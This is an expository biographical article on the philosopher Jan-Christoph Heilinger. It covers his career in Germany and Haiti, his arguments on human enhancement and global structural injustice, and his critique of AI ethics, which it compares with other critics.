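# Jan-Christoph Heilinger: career and work in ethics, from human enhancement to artificial intelligence

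## Who is Jan-Christoph Heilinger, and where has he worked?

Jan-Christoph Heilinger (born 1977) is a German philosopher who works on ethics and political philosophy. Since 2023 he has held the Chair of Moral and Political Philosophy at Witten/Herdecke University, a private university in western Germany. His early work dealt with the ethics of improving human beings by medical and technical means. In his book *Cosmopolitan Responsibility* (2020), he asks what well-off individuals ought to do about global injustice. More recently, he has also written on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI).

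In his Witten/Herdecke University staff profile, *Jan-Christoph Heilinger*, he says he is particularly interested in theories of equality and global justice and how they bear on climate, public health and new technologies. He lists as influences Enlightenment philosophy, feminist and intersectional political philosophy (which studies how disadvantages such as those of sex, race and class combine), and American pragmatism, the tradition of John Dewey, which ties ideas closely to practice. He uses the methods of analytic philosophy, which stresses clear and explicit argument.

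### Some basic ideas

Most of Heilinger's work is in or close to applied ethics, the part of philosophy concerned with what is right in particular fields, such as medicine or technology. One of its older topics is human enhancement, the use of medicine or technology to improve human capacities beyond what health requires. For example, a stimulant is treatment when a doctor prescribes it for an attention disorder, but enhancement when a healthy student takes it before an exam. AI ethics is a newer field. The term covers research, guidelines and advisory bodies concerned with how people ought to build and use AI, including journal articles on biased hiring software and company ethics boards.

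Heilinger took two further ideas from American political philosophers. One is structural injustice, which is unfair disadvantage that arises from social rules and the ordinary actions of many people, often with no single wrongdoer. Iris Marion Young, who did most to develop the idea, illustrated it with a single mother who cannot find a home she can afford, although no landlord or official has treated her illegally or unkindly. Heilinger credits Young with inspiring his whole project on global responsibility.

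Relational equality is the view that equality is chiefly about people relating to one another as equals, not about equal shares of goods. Two people who earn the same are still unequal in this sense if one has to defer to the other or has no say in decisions that affect both. Elizabeth Anderson gave the best-known defence of this view in a 1999 essay, and Heilinger's account of global equality builds on hers.

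### Berlin and the doctorate

Heilinger began his studies in 1998 and attended the University of Cologne, two universities in Paris (Paris IV, the Sorbonne, and Paris X at Nanterre) and Humboldt University in Berlin, where he completed an MA in philosophy in 2003. His entry in IxTheo, a German library catalogue for theology and religious studies, lists literature as well as philosophy among the subjects he studied (*Heilinger, Jan-Christoph 1977-*). After the MA he did a traineeship at De Gruyter, an academic publisher in Berlin that has since published several of his books.

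He then worked until 2010 as a research coordinator at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, a learned society that sets up working groups in which scholars from different fields spend some years on a common question. According to the academy, Heilinger was scientific coordinator of a group on the functions of consciousness that started in 2006. He and the philosopher Matthias Jung edited a volume of its results, *Funktionen des Erlebens* ("Functions of Experience", 2009).

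In the introduction to that volume, Heilinger and Jung argued that conscious experience is as much a part of nature as stones or thunderclouds, but in a different way. They held that some qualities in nature exist only because a living being experiences them, and that only persons can experience some of these. This is philosophy of mind rather than applied ethics, but it shares a theme with Heilinger's early work on enhancement, in which he asked what sort of creature a human being is before asking how far people may alter themselves. The title of his German book on enhancement, *Anthropologie und Ethik des Enhancements*, begins with a word that in German philosophy often means the general theory of human nature.

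Volker Gerhardt, a philosopher at Humboldt University and a member of the academy, was a constant figure in Heilinger's Berlin years. Heilinger later thanked Gerhardt for turning his attention to the role of the individual, and co-edited a volume for Gerhardt's 65th birthday. The other teacher he singles out is Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist philosopher at Columbia University in New York, who strengthened his belief that moral progress is possible.

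Accounts of this period differ slightly on dates. Witten/Herdecke University, his present employer, dates his start at the academy to 2004 and his Humboldt doctorate to 2010. The Global Young Academy, an international association of researchers, gives 2005 and 2009 in its profile, *Jan-Christoph Heilinger*. The university's dates are probably more reliable because they come from a full résumé on a page that he writes in the first person. Both dates for the doctorate may be right, because German universities commonly hold the oral examination first and award the degree certificate only after the candidate has published the dissertation, which can take a year.

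### Zurich and Munich

From 2010 to 2013, Heilinger was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zurich's Centre for Ethics. In 2013 he joined the academic staff of LMU Munich, where he stayed until 2020.

His main task was to run the Munich Center for Ethics (MCE), in German the Münchner Kompetenzzentrum Ethik (MKE). LMU had set up the centre in 2005 to connect research on ethics across its faculties. According to *Munich Center for Ethics (MCE)*, a short history by the Munich Center for NeuroSciences, the centre supported interdisciplinary projects, coordinated the university's teaching in ethics, held public events and kept a research library of about 3,000 volumes.

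According to the centre's first annual report, Münchner Kompetenzzentrum Ethik's *Tätigkeitsbericht Juli 2005* (2006), its founders came from philosophy, medicine, law, theology, biology, sociology and economics. They planned nine fields of research, four on the ethical problems of particular disciplines, such as medicine and business, and five on more basic matters, such as rationality, moral feelings and the handling of risk. A lecture series, the Ethics Forum, covered assisted suicide, patents on human genes, fraud in science, limits for environmental pollutants and the criminal case against the banker Josef Ackermann. Two of the professors applied for a grant to study paternalism, the restriction of people's freedom to protect them from themselves, with medicine as the test case.

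Much of the daily work fell to a full-time academic managing director, supported by a half-time secretary and a few assistants who worked some hours a week. The report lists the philosopher Stephan Sellmaier as director at that time. He sat on the board, chaired evenings of the lecture series and helped to lead the centre's main application for research money. Heilinger later held this position, which English-language pages translate as either "academic director" or "research director". The professors who acted as the centre's spokespersons, Wilhelm Vossenkuhl, Julian Nida-Rümelin and Monika Betzler, ranked above the director, according to the Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice's *The Predecessor Institution MCE*. The duties may have changed between 2006 and 2013, but the post clearly involved organisation as much as research.

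Heilinger also taught while he was director. His second title at LMU was Senior Academic Officer in philosophy, a rank for established staff below the professors. A profile by LMU's European Moral Psychology Research Group, *Jan-Christoph Heilinger*, lists him as both lecturer and director. He was also a project supervisor at the Munich Graduate School for Ethics in Practice, according to his entry at the Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice (CEPP), *Jan-Christoph Heilinger*. The school trains philosophers to work on public and professional ethical questions, according to the centre's page *About the CEPP*.

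In 2016 Heilinger completed his habilitation at LMU, a German postdoctoral qualification that gave him the right to teach philosophy at a university (the *venia legendi*). Candidates normally submit a second major piece of research, on a different topic from their dissertation, and then take an examination by the faculty. Those who pass may use the title *Privatdozent* (PD), and one LMU page lists him as "PD Dr."

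The habilitation matters because German universities have traditionally expected it of applicants for full professorships, though other routes, such as the junior professorship, now exist. It allows a *Privatdozent* to lecture and examine, but he or she has to find a salaried post separately. Many spend years on staff contracts before a university offers them a chair, and Heilinger waited seven years for his.

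He left Munich in 2020. LMU dissolved the centre in 2021, citing structural and personnel changes, and founded the Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice in its place. The new centre was operating by July of that year, when the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition announced in *Dietmar Harhoff on the Board of the new Center for Ethics* (2021) that one of the institute's directors had joined the board.

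### Aachen

From 2020 to 2023 Heilinger was a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer in philosophy and applied ethics at RWTH Aachen, one of Germany's largest technical universities. During this time he began working on AI and writing with two Aachen colleagues, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel.

Heilinger did not hold a chair in Aachen. In the German system, a chair (*Lehrstuhl*) is a full professorship with a small department attached. Its holder usually has a permanent post, represents the subject in the faculty, decides what the group works on, hires its staff and supervises its doctoral students. Postdoctoral researchers work on that staff or on a funded project, as a rule for a fixed term, even if they have the formal qualification for a chair, as Heilinger by then had. Saskia Nagel heads the Chair of Applied Ethics (*Lehrstuhl für Angewandte Ethik*) at RWTH Aachen. The university's publications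 database also describes the chair as a teaching and research area for applied ethics with a focus on technology and the environment. Both subjects recur in what Heilinger has written since.

### Witten/Herdecke

Heilinger became a full professor in 2023, succeeding Matthias Kettner in the chair. The chair belongs to the Department of Philosophy, Politics and Economics, and Heilinger also coordinates the bachelor's programme that combines these three subjects. The department is part of a faculty of management, economics and society. The Global Young Academy calls his post the Chair of Practical Philosophy. This differs only in wording, since "practical philosophy" is the usual German name for ethics and political philosophy together.

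Heilinger leads a group at Witten/Herdecke University that includes the researcher Reza Mosayebi, two adjunct professors and four doctoral students, according to the department's page, *Chair of Moral and Political Philosophy*. They research topics including structural injustice, climate justice, human rights, the critical philosophy of race, medical ethics and AI. The group meets weekly during term for a "research lab", where members and visiting scholars discuss unfinished work and recent publications.

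Outside the university, Heilinger and the philosophers Magali Bessone and Ryoa Chung lead SIRRE, an international research network on structural injustice and relational equality. He also organises the WAWAIS workshops on AI and sustainability with Kempt and Mosayebi. He co-heads a working group on public health ethics run jointly by two German professional societies, one for medical ethics and one for public health, and belongs to a working group on the relations between humans and the Earth system at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. He supports several initiatives, including a network against the abuse of power in science and a society for women in philosophy.

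### Port-au-Prince and research stays

Since 2014, alongside his other appointments, Heilinger has been permanent visiting professor of philosophy (*professeur invité*) at the École Normale Supérieure in Port-au-Prince, a school of the State University of Haiti. "Permanent" means that he has a standing invitation and teaches there regularly, while keeping his main post in Germany. The school is separate from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, where he spent a research stay in 2012.

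In *Cosmopolitan Responsibility*, Heilinger writes that meeting and talking with students and colleagues in Haiti had an important effect on his thinking about the book's topics. One of its three epigraphs is by the Haitian novelist Yanick Lahens, who observes that most of the world lives where "we" do not look, and the cover shows the Greater Antilles, the island group that includes Haiti. His regular teaching in one of the poorest countries of the Americas is relevant background for a book about what people in rich countries owe to the rest of the world, though he does not say which of his arguments changed because of it.

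His other stays abroad were shorter. His university profile lists the University of Zurich (2008, two years before he took up his post there), Columbia University (2009), New York University (2011), Paris (2012), the University of Sydney (2017), the New School for Social Research in New York (2020) and Rutgers University in New Jersey (2023). Rutgers CPLB's *Jan-Christoph Heilinger*, a profile from the university's centre for population-level bioethics (the ethics of health policy for whole populations), lists visits there in both 2020 and 2023.

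That profile's heading still gives Heilinger's old affiliation, the University of Munich, but the text below it places him in Aachen. The Munich pages that list him as current staff are also out of date.

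## What did he argue about human enhancement and global justice?

In *Anthropologie und Ethik des Enhancements* (2010), the published version of his Berlin dissertation, Heilinger asked whether an idea of what a human being is or should be can justify accepting or rejecting human enhancement. People on both sides of the debate rely on such ideas. Some reject a drug or a genetic intervention because they think it would damage something essentially human, while others welcome the same technology because they think remaking oneself is characteristically human.

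He calls arguments of this kind "anthropological". They add to three more familiar concerns: whether an intervention is safe, whether it is fair to those who cannot get it, and whether people choose it freely. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that ethicists should drop appeals to human nature altogether because they obscure the debate. Heilinger wants to keep them, but in a much weaker form than most people who use them intend.

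### What is an anthropological argument?

In *Der normative Grundbegriff „Mensch“*, a short paper based on the book, Heilinger reduces these arguments to one form: do not do A, because A would change the human trait T, and T is valuable for reason R. The trait might be a lifespan of about 80 years, two legs, or the ability to make one's own decisions. In *Anthropological Arguments in the Ethical Debate about Human Enhancement* (2014), a longer English paper, he adds a positive version, which recommends an action because it protects a valuable trait. He also lists reasons people give for valuing a trait, such as the belief that God wanted humans to have it or that evolution has made it the biological optimum.

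Heilinger thinks most such reasons fail. The term "human nature" is too vague, since people have counted both hard work and laziness as part of it and disagree about whether suicide is natural. Even if everyone agreed on what is natural, it would not follow that a natural trait is good, since murder and disease are natural too. An appeal to revelation cannot persuade anyone outside the faith. He adds that people have used supposed natural differences to justify slavery and the oppression of women, though he treats this history more as a warning than as a refutation.

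He still thinks that the idea of being human matters, because people who talk about human beings are also talking about themselves. His solution is to base the value of a trait on agreement. He imagines a public discussion open to everyone who understands themselves as human. Experts would have to make their knowledge understandable, and representatives would speak for those who cannot speak for themselves. A trait would count if all participants could agree to value it. He calls this process "quasi-democratic" and credits John Dewey, John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and Philip Kitcher with the ideas behind it.

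Heilinger deliberately keeps the entry condition loose. He would admit a cyborg, a being that is part organism and part machine, if it could convincingly claim to understand itself as human. He had been interested in cyborgs for some time. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a 2007 essay under his name, "Der Cyborg und die Frage nach dem Menschen" ("The Cyborg and the Question of the Human Being"). Its subtitle refers to the human being whom technical skill has improved and corrected.

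Such a discussion might never take place or end in agreement. Heilinger concedes that people can only approximate it, through political debate, research and dialogue between religions, and that any result would be provisional. He compares the result to a map, which people redraw when they learn more about the terrain or need it for something else. A harder question is why agreement should make a trait valuable, since everyone might agree and be wrong. Heilinger gives a pragmatist answer, claiming to have found only ideas that can guide action, not eternal moral truths.

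### A test case: living to 500

Heilinger cannot hold this discussion by himself, so he proposes four points on which he thinks everyone might agree:

- Human beings are living organisms, and therefore vulnerable and mortal.
- They have minds that depend on a specifically human body, which is why they can share experiences and understand one another.
- They need orientation, because instinct does not settle how they should live.
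- They can decide for themselves what to do and how to understand themselves.

In the 2014 paper he applies these to a treatment that would extend healthy life from about 80 years to 250 or 500. To isolate the anthropological question, he assumes that the treatment carries minimal risk, that society has found a way to pay for pensions, and that everyone treated has given informed consent. People who lived to 500 would still be mortal organisms with human bodies and minds, and they would still need guidance on how to live.

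Self-determination is the only capacity Heilinger worries a much longer life might undermine. He borrows an argument from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote about the very long-lived heroine of Janáček's opera *The Makropulos Affair*. If there is always more time, a person can put off any decision, and choosing may become pointless. Beyond some threshold, people might stop making plans and lose their autonomy. Heilinger does not say where the threshold lies, and he sees no such problem with gradual increases in lifespan like those of the past.

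This objection is fairly speculative, because it depends on a guess about how people with centuries to live would behave. Heilinger writes only that autonomy "might be lost". Williams's essay is better known for a different worry, that an endless life would become tedious. But the example shows how little Heilinger's argument rules out, since even a sixfold increase in the human lifespan raises only one doubt.

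He concludes that anthropological arguments are "widely permissive" and count against enhancement only in rather extreme cases, and that the debate should focus mainly on risk, justice and autonomy. He calls anthropological arguments "elementary" in two senses: they are fundamental to how people understand themselves, and they usually appear only as trace elements in discussions of practical problems. If people changed themselves so much that they were no longer human, these arguments would no longer apply to them, so the arguments cannot show that taking that step would be wrong.

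Reviewing the book in 2012, the philosopher Elif Özmen thought that the relation between anthropology and ethics remained unclear, but that Heilinger had given readers many good reasons to study it thoroughly.

### Does enhancement need an ideal?

Heilinger returned to the topic in three papers with Johann Roduit and Holger Baumann, who both worked at the University of Zurich. In the earliest, *Human enhancement and perfection* (2013), they argued that both camps in the debate have an ideal of the perfect human being. "Bioconservatives", who are wary of enhancement, attack the pursuit of perfection while relying on their own picture of a good human life. "Bioliberals", who would leave the choice to individuals, say they need no such picture but treat the autonomous person as an ideal.

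In *Evaluating human enhancements*, Roduit, Baumann and Heilinger (2015) then asked whether anyone can judge an enhancement without an ideal. They described two ways to judge an improvement. One can compare a person's new state with the old one, or ask whether the change brings the person closer to a goal. Being taller than before is only a change in quantity. To call it an improvement, one has to know what the height is for, such as playing basketball, and at what point more height stops helping.

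They also borrow a numerical example from the political philosopher Ingrid Robeyns. Suppose a society scores 50 out of 100 for justice and can move to either 70 or 55. The smaller immediate gain is the better choice if the best further step from 55 leads to 95, while the best further step from 70 leads to 80. Roduit and his co-authors take this to show that purely backward-looking judgments are short-sighted. That seems right, but it does not quite prove that people need an ideal, because someone who could foresee both paths would only have to compare 80 with 95.

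The main objection to judging enhancements by an ideal of the human is that people in a free society disagree about what a good life is, so whoever sets the ideal imposes their own values on everyone else. The British bioethicist John Harris had raised this concern about Michael Sandel, a prominent critic of enhancement. Roduit and colleagues reply that an ideal can set out the basic goods people need in order to choose among many ways of life, without prescribing one of them. Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities does this. They add that people should be able to revise the ideal.

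This reply deals with the charge of intolerance but has two drawbacks. A list of basic goods describes what is enough for a decent life, and the authors admit that calling this perfection may seem odd. Such a list also gives little guidance on the typical case of enhancement, in which a healthy person who already has enough wants more.

In *Ideas of perfection and the ethics of human enhancement* (2015), Roduit, Heilinger and Baumann examined which assumptions about perfection the enhancement debate should use, but did not try to say what the right ideal would be. In *Human freedom and enhancement* (2014), Heilinger and Katja Crone separated several meanings of "freedom", because both supporters and opponents of enhancement appeal to it, often meaning different things.

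### From enhancement to global justice

Heilinger was already concerned about global inequality in this work. In the 2014 paper, he points out that enhancement would improve the lives of healthy people in rich countries while many others lack clean water, food or medical care. By then he was also writing about cosmopolitanism, the view that all human beings belong to one moral community. In 2013 he published a commentary on health care for asylum seekers, and in 2015 a chapter on whether people can live up to the cosmopolitan ideal.

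*Cosmopolitan Responsibility* is Heilinger's fullest treatment of the subject. In the first half, he sets out the ideas he relies on: cosmopolitanism, relational equality and the pragmatist belief in moral progress. In the second, he addresses challenges, with chapters on whether one person's acts matter, on impartiality and on the inevitability of moral failure. He wants individual action to complement the work of institutions on problems such as climate change, unfair trade and poverty.

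He sets out the central argument more briefly in *Individual responsibility and global structural injustice* (2021). It concerns the responsibilities of well-informed and fairly affluent citizens of rich countries. Heilinger does not deny that other people have responsibilities, but leaves those aside.

### Why are individuals responsible?

Heilinger begins with the collapse of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey factory building in Bangladesh, in April 2013. The collapse killed more than a thousand workers and injured more than two thousand. Heilinger sees the disaster as a symptom of an underlying wrong, which was that people who were already disadvantaged had to work in unsafe conditions for inadequate pay while shoppers elsewhere enjoyed cheap clothes. He treats the case as structural injustice because the shoppers meant no harm and broke no law.

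He offers three grounds for saying that these shoppers, and others like them, bear some responsibility.

Heilinger argues that individuals contribute to a problem even when one person's purchases or car journeys make no measurable difference to it. He uses a test from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Under this test, a person counts as a cause if his or her act is a necessary part of some set of acts that is sufficient for the result. Suppose five people push a car off a cliff when three would have been enough. The car would have gone over even if any one of them had not pushed. But each belongs to a possible group of three that needed all its members, so each is a cause. Heilinger adds a moral premise, that those who cause a problem should help to solve it.

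Heilinger argues that people who enjoy an unjustified advantage are connected to the people harmed by it, even if they did not set up the system. For example, some people's cheap clothes depend on others working in bad conditions. This is close to Iris Marion Young's argument that taking part in a shared unjust structure creates responsibility.

**They are able to help.** Heilinger thinks that two people already have a relationship when the fate of one depends on what the other does, and that refusing to act is a passive contribution to the injustice. He acknowledges that this ground is the most controversial because it requires no earlier connection between the two.

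All three grounds apply to a typical citizen of a rich country. They establish that such a person is responsible, but not what he or she has to do.

### What does an ethos ask of them?

Heilinger argues that people should develop an "ethos of cosmopolitan responsibility", a settled attitude that shapes how a person thinks, feels, talks and acts. He thinks structural injustice persists because people find it normal to treat some human beings as less deserving of concern than others, which is why he prefers an ethos to a list of duties. A single donation does not change what people find normal, and some charity harms the local economy it is supposed to help.

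In practice, the ethos involves learning about global injustice and caring about the people it affects, because understanding alone rarely moves anyone to act. It also involves visible action, and Heilinger's examples include questioning friends who defend inequality, voting, protesting, giving money to organisations that work for reform, refusing to buy certain products, teaching children and writing novels. People may choose among these according to their circumstances. He judges success by how credibly a person lives and communicates the ethos, rather than by how much suffering they directly relieve.

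### Too little, or too much?

One of several objections Heilinger considers is that justice is a task for institutions, so individuals need only follow the rules. He agrees that only institutional reform can end structural injustice. But governments are not carrying out these reforms, and he thinks they will not until many people are visibly committed to equality.

Another objection is that individual action is futile. Heilinger accepts that its direct effects are tiny, but replies that people copy one another, so a fairly small number of "trendsetters" can sometimes change what a whole group regards as normal. His argument depends heavily on this empirical claim. The research he cites on changing social norms shows that such shifts happen, but not that an ordinary person's conduct is likely to start one, or that a change in consumers' attitudes would lead to better trade rules. His reply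 works best as a reason to join a movement that others are also joining.

The objection that his view demands too much starts from the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible ("ought implies can"). There are too many injustices for anyone to respond to them all, and constant guilt might make people give up. Unusually, Heilinger accepts that some demands will remain unmet. He thinks that privileged people cannot live a fully moral life as long as the injustice lasts, and that a theory that implied otherwise would be misleading. He sees this as a fact about an unjust world more than a reason for personal guilt, and hopes it will motivate people to seek reform.

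Anyone who holds firmly to "ought implies can" will not be satisfied, since Heilinger gives up part of the principle instead of showing that his view complies with it. He himself raises the opposite worry, that people who may choose what to do may choose to do very little. He answers that those who really see the extent of the injustice will feel more demands on them. That may be true of people who already have the ethos, but his answer gives others no minimum to meet.

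### Edited books and the SIRRE network

Heilinger has also edited books on related subjects. PhilPeople lists him as an editor of *The Philosophy of Human Rights* (2011), on the disputed foundations of those rights. With S. Karly Kehoe and Eva Alisic he edited *Responsibility for Refugee and Migrant Integration* (2019), which combines research from several fields with personal experience. In his chapter, he argues that well-off citizens share responsibility for helping newcomers join their society.

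He also edited Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021), which includes commentaries by Amia Srinivasan, Susan Neiman and Rahel Jaeggi. Kitcher studies the abolition of slavery, the widening of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love, and looks for a method to make such progress less dependent on chance. Heilinger continues his own work on these questions with Bessone and Chung in the SIRRE network, which Witten/Herdecke University spells out as "Structural Injustice and Responsibility for Relational Equality".

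## What does he think is wrong with AI ethics?

When Heilinger turned to AI in Aachen, he had colleagues who worked on it. Kempt and Nagel published a paper in 2021 on using AI in medical diagnosis, and Kempt's publication list includes a German book chapter on AI in medicine that the two wrote with Heilinger. The university's record of a paper that Heilinger wrote with Kempt and Nagel (2023) lists the Internet of Production, a large Aachen research programme on linking data from factories, as a funder.

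He set out his view of the field in *The Ethics of AI Ethics. A Constructive Critique*, published in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper cites Iris Marion Young's book *Responsibility for Justice* and Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 essay on equality. Both writers had already influenced *Cosmopolitan Responsibility*.

Many institutions had published AI ethics guidelines by then. Munn (2022) noted in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that government agencies alone had issued more than 50 sets of principles. Deutsche Telekom had its own guidelines, and the Vatican had the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Many of these documents repeated the same five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which roughly means that people can understand a system and know who answers for it.

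Heilinger's title refers to an ethics *of* AI ethics, since giving ethical advice has consequences. Advisers can direct attention to the wrong problems, or help a company look responsible when it is not. Heilinger sorts the field's problems into conceptual ones (how people in the field think about AI), substantive ones (what they discuss) and procedural ones (how they go about it). He calls his critique "constructive" because he also proposes remedies.

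### Hype and infrastructure

On the conceptual side, Heilinger wants AI ethicists to counter the hype about AI and to understand it as "ubiquitous infrastructure".

A society depends on infrastructure such as water pipes and the power grid. Few people can choose to do without it, and most notice it only when it fails. Much AI is like this. Software that ranks search results, screens loan applications or flags suspicious benefit claims affects many people who never decided to use it.

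People who picture AI as a single remarkable machine, such as a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit, will ask what the machine ought to decide. Comparing AI to a power grid instead leads them to ask who has access, who pays, who controls it and whether anyone can opt out.

Hype can also do harm itself. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, observes that "AI" has become a catch-all label for projects that people described in more technical terms ten years earlier. The label sells products and attracts investment and research money. On this view, an ethicist who accepts it without question is helping with the marketing. Munn cites a related paradox from the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who pointed out that people hail AI as revolutionary, yet there is strong resistance to updating the law to deal with it.

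The comparison with infrastructure is limited because some AI systems write letters and carry out plans, which a power grid does not do. Even if AI is everywhere, it still matters how a particular system behaves and whether its users can control it. The comparison is most useful for suggesting questions to ask in addition to these.

### Injustice in the background

Heilinger's substantive criticism is that AI ethics neglects important issues. His example is "structural background injustices", the unfair conditions that exist before anyone builds or installs an AI system.

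Suppose a company uses software to shortlist job applicants. An ethicist might check whether it rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. But software that passes this test could still favour applicants whose parents could support them through an unpaid internship. The people who labelled its training data might also have worked for very low pay. Better software would not solve either problem.

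At about the same time, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues found evidence of this neglect in papers from FAccT and AIES, two of the field's main conferences. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), they reported that the papers' goals were often commendable, but that most considered the harm AI does to marginalised groups only superficially. They recommended more work on concrete uses of AI, people's experiences and the history of unequal power. Their study supports Heilinger's claim, although it covers only two conferences.

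The criticism is probably less true now than it was in 2022. *Considering the Social and Economic Sustainability of AI*, an article that calls for a "structural turn", acknowledges that debates on AI ethics increasingly consider effects on society, such as those on democracy. But Buddeberg argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* that the use of AI in almost every area of life makes existing injustices worse.

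*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies Young's idea of structural injustice to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. It also uses the political philosopher Maeve McKeown's distinction between "avoidable" and "deliberate" injustice. An injustice is avoidable if powerful agents could change the unjust structure but fail to, and deliberate if they could change it but keep it in place for their own gain. Young had treated homelessness simply as structural injustice, but McKeown counts it as avoidable. *The Benchmark Trap* classes the injustices of AI testing as avoidable too.

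This distinction matters in applying Heilinger's earlier theory to AI, because that theory was about people, such as shoppers, who each have very little influence. In AI, a fairly small number of companies build the most widely used systems and can change them. Spreading responsibility evenly over everyone who uses AI would assign these companies too little of it.

### Who takes part

Heilinger's procedural criticism is that AI ethics needs procedures and forums that are more inclusive and better informed about philosophical ethics.

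One such forum was the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI. *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists several members who worked in philosophy, including Mark Coeckelbergh, Luciano Floridi and Thomas Metzinger. The group spent nine months on guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Metzinger then criticised the guidelines in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, a commentary that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. He called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He thought the idea of trustworthy AI was nonsense, because only human beings can be trustworthy.

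Metzinger's experience suggests that inviting philosophers is not enough, since the group kept an idea that one of its own philosophers thought was confused. Inclusion can also fail. Munn cites the Partnership on AI, whose members come from universities, civil society, industry and the media. According to one critic, its recommendations consistently matched what the companies wanted. In 2019 Google announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review its AI projects, but gave it no power to veto them. A forum can therefore meet both of Heilinger's conditions and still achieve little if nobody has to act on its advice.

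His two conditions may also conflict, because including more of the people AI affects gives more weight to ordinary experience, while asking for better philosophy gives more weight to specialists. In *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, Frank and Klincewicz ask who counts as an AI ethicist and what qualifications they should have.

Heilinger proposed an open public discussion of human enhancement, which suggests one way to combine the two. In AI ethics, too, philosophers could clarify concepts and test arguments without having the final say. That would also help answer the suspicion that a philosopher who recommends more philosophy is promoting his own profession.

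### What does "AI justice" add?

Heilinger says his proposals bring the perspective of "AI justice" into AI ethics, although justice was already one of the field's five common principles.

A developer can read "justice" in a set of guidelines as a requirement for the product, for example that it should not discriminate. AI justice is a wider assessment that includes the social and economic conditions in which people make and use the product. A fair tool can be part of an unjust arrangement, which a developer who looks only at the tool will miss.

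Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, made a similar point in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He wrote that the moral properties of algorithms come from the social systems around them, not from within the models. Like Heilinger, he draws on John Rawls, whose theory of justice is about a society's main institutions.

Heilinger's stated aim is AI that "actually improves human lives and living together", which goes further than avoiding harm. The words "living together" also fit the idea of relational equality that he took from Anderson. For example, a benefits office that replaced its staff with software might pay everyone the correct amount, but it would still be unequal on Anderson's view if claimants were left in a humiliating position, unable to question a decision or speak to an official.

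### Should AI ethics be repaired or abandoned?

Heilinger wants to improve AI ethics by making AI justice part of it. Munn, a media scholar at Western Sydney University, is more pessimistic. He also uses the term "AI justice". His paper appeared about seven weeks after Heilinger's, but he had submitted it a month before Heilinger's came out, so the two probably arrived at the term separately.

Munn thinks that ethical principles for AI are useless, for three reasons:

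- They are meaningless, because terms such as "fairness" and "sustainability" can mean almost anything. Even the oil and gas industry promotes AI as a way to be sustainable.
- They are isolated, because developers learn and work in places that largely ignore ethics. A survey of 12 Australian university curricula found that they covered professional conduct but not the good of society or the planet.
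- They are toothless, because nobody faces a penalty for breaking them.

He supports this with two studies of software developers. In one, researchers told students and professional developers to consider a professional code of ethics, and found no discernible difference between them and a control group. In the other, researchers interviewed people at five companies that developed AI. All of them agreed that ethics was important, but all said their development work didn't take it into account.

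These are good reasons to doubt that a code changes much by itself. But principles may still be useful to legislators and courts, who may do more with them than programmers do. Munn himself cites a call for legislation to come quickly after the principles.

Munn also argues that principles take money and effort away from better work. He would rather people examined the systems of oppression around AI, which he calls AI justice, and did practical work on accuracy and auditing. Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, which introduces an interview with him, stresses that he does not want technology to develop in an ethical vacuum. He and Heilinger therefore agree on much of what is missing. But Heilinger's remedies of better concepts, a wider range of topics and more inclusive forums do not force a company to do anything, so Munn's complaint that principles are toothless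 also applies to them.

Munn draws on the German ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who surveyed 22 sets of guidelines and found that they had no means of enforcement and that economic incentives easily overrode their values. Hagendorff has also written about the field's blind spots, including badly paid online "clickwork", the environmental impact of AI and the habit of considering only human beings. He wants the field to be sensitive to suffering, which animals share. The first two blind spots fit easily into Heilinger's idea of AI justice, but the third does not, because Heilinger describes his goal in terms of human lives and his theory of justice starts from equality between persons.

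Mühlhoff takes a similar view to Heilinger on both hype and structure. He argues that many harms of AI can be seen only by looking at society as a whole, because they arise from habits that are reasonable or even fun for each person. He wants ethicists to develop an "ethos of seeing structures", which resembles the ethos Heilinger asks of citizens of rich countries.

They differ more on what philosophy can contribute. Heilinger works with the methods of analytic philosophy and wants AI ethics to use more philosophical ethics. Mühlhoff thinks much of philosophical ethics is part of the problem, because it relies on judging simplified cases out of context and concentrates on the individual moral agent. He wants ethicists to question their own assumptions and the interests behind them before they say what ought to happen.

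He is also much harsher about technical work on fairness. In his view, researchers who look for bias in AI systems are doing the industry's work for free unless they also confront the economic interests behind it. This goes too far as a general rule, because someone denied a loan by a biased system has good reason to want the bias fixed, whoever profits from it. Heilinger's approach leaves room for such work, since he wants to widen AI ethics rather than replace what it already does.

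### Would it help developers?

*AI through the looking glass*, an empirical study of structural challenges in AI, notes that ethics guidelines usually address developers and their companies, so they have to be practical. The disadvantage is that they often leave out problems that developers cannot solve. Heilinger's wider AI ethics would include those problems, but it may be harder to use. For example, an engineer can measure whether a hiring program makes more mistakes about one group than another, but cannot do much about unequal schooling.

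One might also ask why unequal schooling is a matter for AI ethics. In *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, O'Hara (2026) remarks that potential problems do not usually lead to a new discipline, and that there is no ethics of hammers or printing. If an injustice is much older than AI, people who work on education or labour law may understand it better than AI ethicists.

The best reply is that different people need different guidance. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti 2025) distinguishes three kinds of work in the field, each with its own research questions and expertise. If that is right, nobody should expect the same document to guide both an engineer testing a program and a parliament regulating an industry. Background injustice also matters to the narrower decision of whether to use a system in a particular place. A city that knows its police have long treated one district unfairly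 has a reason not to train software on their arrest records.

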